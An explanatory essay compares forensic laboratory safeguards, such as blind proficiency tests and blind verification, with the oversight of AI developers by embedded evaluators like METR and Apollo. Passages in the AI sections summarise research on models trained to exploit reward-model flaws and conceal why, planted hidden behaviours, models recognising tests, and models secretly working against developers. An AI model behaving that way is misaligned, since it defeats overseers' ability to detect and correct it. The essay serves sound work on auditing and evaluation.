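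In its February report, *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee welcomed a national forensic service but said it must operate independently of the police. The committee also wanted the government to set up a National Institute for Forensic Science that year, to protect specialist skills and oversee good practice while the larger reform took shape. It had proposed such an institute in 2019, in the UK Parliament's *Forensic science and the criminal justice system*.

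The committee's model was Scotland. A Scottish witness told the UK Parliament that the country had merged four laboratories, four fingerprint bureaus and the crime scene units of eight police forces into one organisation. A law that came into effect in 2013 then created a "sterile corridor" between police and forensic investigations. Scotland's Forensic Services works for the police, for prosecutors and for the body that investigates complaints against the police. It is managed separately from the national police force but belongs to the Scottish Police Authority, which also oversees that force. This gives it less independence than Houston's laboratory has but more than the English plan would provide.

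The government replied in April. It agreed to create the national forensic service but was less enthusiastic about the sterile corridor, and relied on the regulator to protect impartiality. Miller, a barrister, points out that the new service would not be fully in place until 2034, and that the government largely ignored the committee's request for an interim institute. Gallop wrote to Jones that the plan would "condemn the public to many more miscarriages of justice". This is a forecast, and Gallop has long been committed to private laboratories, but both parliamentary inquiries agreed with her about the risk of bias.

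### Does separation itself make a difference?

No published study appears to isolate the effect of separation on errors, delays or costs. One success in Houston and one failure in Washington are too few to show whether separation works. England is even weaker evidence, because its government changed the ownership, funding and number of laboratories within a few years.

The effect of independence is hard to study well because independent laboratories are rare and cities often create them after a scandal. A laboratory at its worst point is likely to improve somewhat whoever runs it. The city usually brings in a new director, more money and better procedures at the same time, as Houston did. Comparing Houston before and after 2014 therefore measures the combined effect of independence and these other changes.

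Errors are also hard to count, because in real casework nobody usually knows the right answer, and the errors that come to light depend on who is looking. The Washington laboratory's faults became public because prosecutors paid for second opinions. Another laboratory with the same error rate would have had fewer known errors if its customers had checked its work less often. A researcher who counted scandals or withdrawn reports could easily conclude that the more open laboratory was worse.

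Figures on delay and cost can be misleading, although both look easier to measure. A laboratory can shorten its queue by refusing difficult work or sending it elsewhere, and evidence from a murder takes longer to test than a drug sample. Across the United States, the backlog of DNA requests grew by 85 percent between 2011 and 2017 despite nearly a billion dollars in federal grants, so a newly independent laboratory could slow down for reasons unrelated to its management. In England, the cost figures were so scattered that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, estimated in 2014 that working out what the police spent on forensics would mean examining 372 documents.

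The best available way to compare police and independent laboratories would be to send both the same samples with known answers, disguised as ordinary cases. Researchers could attach the same background story to each sample, such as a suspect's confession, and check whether police laboratories were more likely to report a false match. This would control for differences in the laboratories' casework and in how hard people look for errors.

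A study comparing error rates in police and independent laboratories would need about 2,300 samples in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 1 percent and 2 percent, using the usual standard of statistical significance. It would need more if errors clustered in a few bad laboratories, as they probably do. Police laboratories would also have to agree to take part, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

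## Which safeguards inside a laboratory catch bias and error?

Houston's independent laboratory has mixed disguised test cases into its examiners' work since 2015. A police laboratory could do the same, because most internal safeguards do not depend on who runs the laboratory. These safeguards either keep irrelevant information away from examiners or find mistakes that examiners have already made. They help much less when the method itself is unreliable.

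### Controlling what examiners know

The simplest defence against contextual bias is to put someone between the detective and the examiner. Houston set up a division of case managers in late 2015. They take requests, collect evidence from the police property room, deliver it to the right section and answer most of the detectives' questions. Harder questions go to a supervisor, not to the examiner doing the test.

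How much an examiner needs to know depends on the work. Houston's toxicologists could once read the whole police file. Under the new system, they received barcoded tubes of blood and were told the type of offence, because a fatal crash calls for extra tests. DNA analysts still needed more, such as where on a shirt the victim said her attacker had left semen. Some information that was meant to be withheld also got through, because officers wrote comments on the packaging and the police computer system passed on suspects' names.

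*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives two good reasons why examiners should not consider context such as a suspect's confession, even if it makes guilt more likely and so could improve their accuracy. Examiners get their picture of the case from police and prosecutors, who may leave things out or slant them, and weighing all the evidence is not the examiner's job.

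Linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed in 2015, controls the order in which information arrives. With a fingerprint, it works roughly like this:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone, and records its features and whether it is clear enough to compare.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. If the comparison changes the examiner's mind about the first print, the examiner records the change and the reason for it.
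4. Any other information the examiner needs comes last.

An examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may find its details in a smudge. Recording the smudge's details before seeing the print reduces this risk. It cannot stop later information from influencing the conclusion, but it leaves a record that a defence lawyer can question. It would have done little about Fred Zain, who falsified his records.

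### Checking one examiner against another

In many laboratories, the second examiner who verifies a conclusion already knows what the first one decided. Scurich and Albright (2026) argue in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that this reinforces errors and creates a false impression of agreement. They cite no proof that blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion, works better in practice, and they call for research on it.

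In a blind verification, a manager hides the first examiner's notes and conclusion from a second examiner, who analyzes the evidence independently. If their conclusions differ, the two discuss the evidence. If they still disagree, a third examiner does a separate analysis. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Houston's firearms section completed 40 blind verifications by the end of 2018. In eight of them, or 20 percent, the examiners reached different conclusions and had a discussion. No case needed a third examiner.

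Disagreement seems to have been rarer when the second examiner could see the first one's answer. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, found only one documented disagreement over a comparison in the section's blind test cases between 2018 and June 2021. The two sets of cases may have differed in difficulty, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the first answer suppresses disagreement. Discussion can also suppress it if the junior examiner gives way. If a laboratory keeps both original answers on file, a court can at least see that its examiners disagreed.

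### How Houston tests its examiners

Most proficiency tests are open, meaning the examiner knows it is a test, so they can make a laboratory look better than it is. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories produced false negatives and false positives more often on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests.

Open tests can also be too easy. Scurich and Albright note that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a major supplier, acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. Error rates on its firearms tests are usually 1 percent or less. But in 2023 the company asked examiners to compare four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of them. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun. On the other three, 19 percent of the answers were false matches. A professional association concluded that examiners had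 made real mistakes and that some had let irrelevant information or expectations influence them.

Houston's quality division, which is separate from the sections that do casework, runs the blind tests. The division invents a suspect, obtains a real police case number and submits the evidence through the police property room, in the name of an officer who has agreed to take part. It then compares the examiner's reported result with the expected answer.

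It is hard to make a fake test case that analysts mistake for a real one. Analysts spotted some tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the staff who prepared the tests began writing with their other hand. A fingerprint analyst noticed prints on a crowbar in places where nobody would normally hold it. Analysts who correctly identify a test win a coffee-shop gift card, and those who guess wrong pay a dollar.

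The table shows Hundl and colleagues' results from September 2015 to December 2018. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Discipline | Tests submitted | Tests completed | Errors reported | Tests detected | 95% upper limit on error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxicology | 396 | 381 | 0 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Suspected drugs | 291 | 284 | 0 | 31 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 120 | 107 | 0 | 1 | 2.8% |
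| Fingerprint processing | 44 | 34 | 0 | 3 | 8% |
| Firearms | 26 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 11% |
| Forensic biology, including DNA | 36 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Phones and computers | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 26% |
| Audio and video | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 53% |
| **Total** | **932** | **861** | **0** | **51** | |

Hundl and colleagues give slightly higher totals, 973 tests submitted and 901 completed, because they include blind verifications. The table omits these because the examiners knew they were taking part. Analysts recognized about 6 percent of all completed samples as tests, but the figure was 11 percent for drug tests and 12 percent for firearms tests.

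The supplies cost about $30,000 in 2018, most of it for blood samples. The laboratory spent about the same on open tests. Staff time costs much more, and Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme needs at least two full-time employees. Although Houston's laboratory is independent of the police, it could not easily run this programme, its best safeguard, without them, because they supply case numbers, officers' names, and drugs and guns they would otherwise destroy.

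### What zero errors can prove

An examiner who makes no errors in a set of tests may still have a substantial error rate. If the true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent.

With 300 tests, the limit is about 1 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With 30 tests, it is about 10 percent, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. The limit is the highest error rate at which a perfect score would not be very surprising, not an estimate of how often the examiner is wrong.

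Houston's firearms section had a target of one blind case a month from mid-2018, so it would need 25 years to complete 300. Toxicology would reach 300 much sooner, since its goal for 2025 was 156 blind cases, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) for January. Laboratories could pool their results in the slower disciplines, but a pooled figure might hide one bad laboratory among several good ones.

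Even a large set of blind tests can provide little evidence about a particular kind of error. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* covers 317 blind cases, of which 228 contained alcohol and 89 did not. Only the 89 could reveal a false positive, so with no errors the upper limit for the false positive rate is about 3 percent, not the 1 percent that all 317 cases would give.

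The tests also have to resemble the difficult cases. The DNA samples in Hundl and colleagues' programme each came from one person, which makes them far easier to interpret than the mixtures that got Washington's laboratory into trouble. The programme's finding of "no errors" also depends on what counts as an error. In one test, an analyst captured only part of a phone's text messages. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work. The laboratory changed its procedures after each test but counted both as satisfactory.

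Firearms results depend even more on the scoring. Neuman and colleagues analysed 558 determinations from 51 blind cases between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they answered "inconclusive" in 40 percent of the determinations, and the laboratory did not count this as an error. It had deliberately included damaged bullets and other hard cases, so some of these answers were probably right.

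Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 31 percent of the pairs from the same gun and 74 percent of the pairs from different guns. An innocent suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet would therefore often get an inconclusive answer instead of an exclusion. That caution might be justified, but a score of zero errors does not reflect how often this happens.

Examiners may also become more cautious when they recognise a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of Houston's data by Nicholas Scurich, Stout and others, which found that examiners who spotted a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive". The analysis covered only 11 examiners, who spotted few of the tests. Other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal that published the analysis has opened an investigation. If the finding is correct, open tests may underestimate errors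 because examiners avoid questions they would answer in real casework.

### Accreditation and outside investigation

An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory meets a published standard, which for most forensic laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory writes down its procedures, and assessors visit to inspect records, equipment and staff training. They list any failures, the laboratory corrects them, and the assessors return periodically. In December 2025, assessors reassessed how Houston's laboratory handles evidence and found no failures.

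Accreditation is good at finding missing manuals, untrained staff and poor records, all problems that West Virginia's laboratory had in the 1980s. It is worse at finding wrong results in well-kept files. Assessors review only a sample of the work, and in Washington they missed the firearms problem.

People who know about a problem also need somewhere to report it. In Texas they can go to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body whose members include scientists and a criminal defence lawyer. It receives complaints from outsiders and disclosures from laboratories about their own mistakes. The commission decides which cases to investigate, examines the records and publishes its findings and recommendations. It doesn't decide whether a defendant is guilty.

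The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Commission Investigative Reports* lists 2025 reports on a complaint about blood alcohol testing at a state laboratory in Houston and a disclosure by Harris County's institute about its own drug testing. If West Virginia had had such a commission, Zain's subordinates could have taken their complaint there when their superiors ignored it. But a commission that relies on complaints will miss errors that nobody notices. The Texas commission also has limited resources. Its *14th Annual Report* (2025) gives a budget of about $554,000 for the year, plus $162,000 from licensing fees.

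The Texas Forensic Science Commission can look beyond the laboratory named in a complaint. Its *Complaint 21.27 Final Report* (2024) used Houston's blind tests to examine how well firearms examiners tell matching items from non-matching ones. According to minutes in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) papers for March, Stout told his board in January 2026 that the commission would probably make significant changes to how firearms examiners test evidence and report results.

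### When the method is at fault

A neutral examiner can follow every procedure and still be wrong if the method does not work. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has "foundational validity" if studies show that it is accurate enough for its purpose, that an examiner who repeats the test gets the same answer, and that different examiners agree. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner used it properly in a particular case.

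Case managers, blind verification and accreditation mostly help with the second kind. They help less with bite marks, for which the council found nothing close to adequate evidence. Two dentists who know nothing about the suspect might independently match his teeth to a wound, but if both had learned the same mistaken rule about how teeth mark skin, their agreement would not show that the match was correct.

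A second examiner can catch far fewer errors when both examiners tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a method wrongly matches 1 in 20 pairs from different sources. If two examiners made mistakes independently, they would both wrongly match 1 in 400. But if the mistakes occur because some pairs look alike, the second examiner will see the same resemblance, and the rate could stay near 1 in 20.

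Many forensic methods depend on judgement, so the council recommended "black-box" studies to test them. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* explains the design. Researchers who know which pairs of samples match give many pairs to examiners and count the right and wrong answers, without examining how the examiners reached them. The council judged fingerprint comparison valid, but said the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. It found only one suitable study of firearms comparison, which was not enough to establish that method's validity.

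Later studies have not settled the firearms question. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* tested 228 examiners, who were rarely wrong when they gave a definite answer but often answered "inconclusive". In Ames II, another large study, more than 40 percent of answers were inconclusive, according to *A call for open science in forensics*. Critics say such studies report low error rates partly because they let examiners skip the hard questions. Undark quotes a team that reviewed 28 validation studies and found flaws "so grave that they render the studies invalid". It also quotes Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician who agrees that the error rates are unknown but says that good imaging and statistical methods produce good results.

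The critics are right that an inconclusive answer should not count as correct. Counting every inconclusive answer as wrong would also be misleading, because some bullets are too damaged for anyone to compare. A fair study would include damaged items on purpose, decide in advance which ones should be judged inconclusive, and report all the answers.

### Do AI evaluation methods work?

Many AI evaluation methods have a similar problem. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) call the practices for evaluating AI systems "strikingly thin" and say they rely too much on fixed sets of questions, internal demonstrations and short tests. The criticism also comes from inside the industry. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for AI developers, write in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the usual fixed tests have doubtful validity and that case-by-case testing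 is hard to scale up.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests, each sent once in English. This result supports a claim about similar requests, but it does not show that the model is safe against someone who spends a week rewording a request or translates it into another language.

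Small choices in a test can also change the result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the prompt's wording and the model's settings are part of what a test measures, so two careful evaluators could get different scores for the same model. AI agents, which take many steps on their own, are even harder to test consistently. Participants at a workshop summarised in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many existing practices suit agents poorly. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) adds that some models can recognise when they are being tested.

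Kalkar and colleagues want each finding, even one from a valid method, to apply only to the model version and setting that the evaluator tested, so a new version would need another review. This resembles the council's idea of validity as applied. However, developers may update their models faster than anyone can repeat the tests.

### Which safeguards could AI evaluators use?

The table matches laboratory safeguards with possible counterparts in AI evaluation. The matches and the status given for each are inferences, and some evaluators may already use these safeguards privately.

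| Laboratory safeguard | Counterpart for AI evaluators | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager | A go-between who passes on technical facts but not the cost of a delayed release | **Untried** |
| Sequential unmasking | Grading a transcript before reading the developer's explanation | **Untried** |
| Blind verification | A second grader who does not know the model's name or the first grade | **Exists** in research, but not as a standard safeguard |
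| Blind proficiency test | A model with a planted fault, submitted as ordinary work | **Proposed**; open versions exist |
| Accreditation | An outside check of the evaluator's staff and methods | **Beginning**, with few agreed standards |
| Outside investigation | A public body that hears complaints about evaluators | **Untried** |

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plans before testing. These plans could fix the number of attempts, the grading rules and when testing stops. They should also allow unplanned tests, because nobody can list every strange behaviour in advance, but the evaluator would report those tests separately.

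On the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and learn the names only after voting. Safety evaluators could likewise remove model names from transcripts before a person or another AI model grades them. A model's style may still give it away, much as neat handwriting gave away Houston's blood samples.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes the nearest thing to a proficiency test for AI evaluators. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first gave it documents describing many such flaws, some of them invented, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to avoid revealing why. The model also began to exploit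 flaws that were in the documents but not in this second stage, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine its internal workings and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it failed. This suggests that access matters, but only one team lacked it, so the failure could also be due to that team's skill or luck.

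The exercise was an open test, since the teams knew they were looking for something. It also used only one model, which had a planted fault. A proper proficiency test would include some models without one, just as Houston's blood samples included some without alcohol. Otherwise an evaluator who reported a fault every time would get a perfect score.

Later work has used more models, but the evaluators it tested were automated. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent solved the same puzzle in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, provides 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that direct questioning does not reveal. Tools that worked well on their own did not always help an AI agent find these behaviours, so evaluators need to test the whole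 process as well as each tool.

A blind version would need a developer's help, as Houston's programme needs help from the police. The developer would submit a model with a planted fault as if it were an ordinary commission, and an outside body would keep the record of the fault and score the evaluator's report. Each test might take weeks of skilled work, so there would be few of them. An evaluator that found the fault in all of 30 test models could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in ten.

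## How independent are AI evaluators today?

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators mostly have their own managers, and some refuse developers' money, so they already have much of what the 2009 committee wanted for crime laboratories. They are less independent in that the developers choose them, decide what they can see, and can remove evidence from what they publish.

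### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the leading AI companies to admit embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the main passage. Amodei wanted evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access", check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how the company trains its models and the finished product. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

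Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker, because a company can have an outside partner without giving it access close to an employee's.

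Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. On October 15 it said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements because the partners are credible and the company signed voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge. Its wording supports the criticism, since assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. An evaluator whose access is fitted to a particular question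 is much less likely than one with an employee's access to come across a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

### What the agreements allow

The table compares the main terms of five arrangements. OpenAI's and Apollo's terms are those that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Payment | Redactions, and what the evaluator may reveal about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for a team of six | Pledged as ongoing | None, but free use of models | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so and whether findings depended on it |
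| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Five-year investment plan | Anthropic pays | No agreed standard for reporting |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Four months | Unclear | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from one large training run | Unclear | METR takes no developer's money | Unclear |
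| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Unclear | Unclear | Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward this behavior, that determined testing does not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

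Under one of Apollo's terms, it cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could keep an important warning out of a report. In West Virginia, Fred Zain's subordinates said they had watched him record results from blank test plates. Under a rule like Apollo's, an investigator who could not prove this some other way would have needed the laboratory's confirmation to publish it.

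METR's work at OpenAI is narrower in subject but gives METR more freedom within it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

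Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to monitor training and make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well improve safety, but it is not much of an outside check on OpenAI if it is done mainly for OpenAI's own staff.

### Who manages and pays the evaluators

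METR and Apollo employees answer to their own organisations, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot promote or dismiss them. They have more administrative separation than Houston's chemists had when police commanders overruled their managers. Separation is harder to maintain in daily work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies METR's team with equipment and office space. METR's staff will also spend much of their time among the people whose work they are judging.

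METR has gone furthest towards financial independence. Most of its funding comes from donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It has a small contract with the European AI Office, and the UK government's AI Security Institute is among its funders.

METR does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment, which is partly true. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and free tokens for testing are no more suspicious than the drugs and guns that Houston's police supply for blind tests. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and would otherwise have to buy them. A developer that withdrew them could disrupt work unrelated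 to the evaluation of its models.

By contrast, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes plans to test models, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better than direct payment, but that neither exists yet.

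Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic. It has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps businesses and governments adopt AI. This gives it a reason to want accurate findings, because an unsafe model could harm Accenture and its clients. But Accenture has also built part of its business on the product, so bad findings could embarrass it, which gives it a reason to keep them quiet. Few crime laboratories have had a conflict like this. Britain's Forensic Science Service depended on the police as customers, but it did not also buy a product from them.

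In October Anthropic published criteria under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to easily survive losing Anthropic's fees, but Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation, could depend on them much more.

Goodfire has a different kind of financial tie. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Although the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, the company might hope for another offer, and its owners would have little to gain from offending a likely buyer.

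### Who chooses them, and what they see

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of these evaluators themselves. Both picked METR, which has publicly criticised developers, so they do not seem to have looked only for the friendliest evaluators. But an evaluator that wants to be chosen again still has to consider how developers will react to its reports. There are proposals to let someone else choose the evaluators, but none were in force at either company.

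The developer also decides what an evaluator can examine. METR's most thorough investigation so far took place at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of that acceleration came from AI. If a company uses its models to help build their successors, outsiders might have very little time to notice a dangerous advance.

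Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but gave METR more access than METR expected. METR saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models but neither requested nor received permission to use the models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements. A crime laboratory in that position would review another laboratory's notes without examining the evidence.

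The access still produced something that outsiders could not have found. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. A private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

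### The fight over publication

Anthropic's Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared losing trade secrets.

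The companies were particularly worried that embedded staff could take what they learned to a rival. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since signed agreements with both companies, so any such bar can apply only to individuals. Even that would be a burden for a small organisation, which would need a separate team for each developer. Observers could do more harm, because a developer's employee who has doubts about a safety test is less likely to mention them in front of a colleague.

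The fear of leaks is reasonable, since embedded evaluators could learn things worth a great deal to a competitor. To try to prevent leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules deal with accidental leaks better than with an evaluator who later takes a job at a rival.

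Another person told Reuters that the information a company considers most valuable can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a company trains a model may show both why the model is dangerous and how a competitor could build one like it.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR published its findings on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

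METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

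METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR did not endorse this reasoning and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

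Anthropic's reason is serious. If the main danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would make things worse. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the same details secret, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered or whether Anthropic removed only what it had to.

Some of the evidence is public. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and found that since October 2025 scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The public evidence is therefore consistent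 with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the pace, and the case for "about twice" relies partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

Readers of METR's report at least know where the gaps are, unlike readers of the North Carolina reports, from which analysts omitted negative blood tests without saying so.

Redaction rights have not always led to redactions. METR's three earlier and current arrangements with Anthropic make an odd sequence:

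| Publication (2026) | What METR had examined | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March | Internal models and non-public evidence from four companies | Approve disclosure of non-public evidence, with no editorial control | Little of importance |
| Review of a risk report, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto publication or redact anything | Nothing |
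| Assessment of acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report, and METR then asked it which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. The public report states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. For the October review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments.

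Anthropic removed nothing when it had the most power over publication, and removed the most after it gave up its veto. The most likely explanation is that the October reviewers had read only one internal report, while the November team had seen much more that a competitor would want. If so, developers will probably redact more as they give evaluators more access, unless their agreements limit what counts as confidential.

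Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says the science of these risks is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's verdict alone. Outside scientists might have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgement on difficult questions. Published evidence would also help them recognise when an evaluator is too friendly to a developer. METR's November report falls well short of this standard, although the decision to remove the evidence was not METR's.

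Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including METR and Transluce, have tried to set minimum terms for evaluators' access, independence and transparency through a standard called AEF-1. A shared standard could help a small evaluator resist bad terms, because the developer would find it harder to get another evaluator to accept them. But adoption is voluntary, and AEF-1 has not settled the terms for embedded evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic said there were no standards for what they should see or how they should report it.

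### Are evaluators too close to developers?

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. The post came out in mid-September, before METR's embedded team started work, and makes four main criticisms.

The most serious problem is that METR's staff and Anthropic's belong to the same social world. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors face much stricter rules, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic under those rules.

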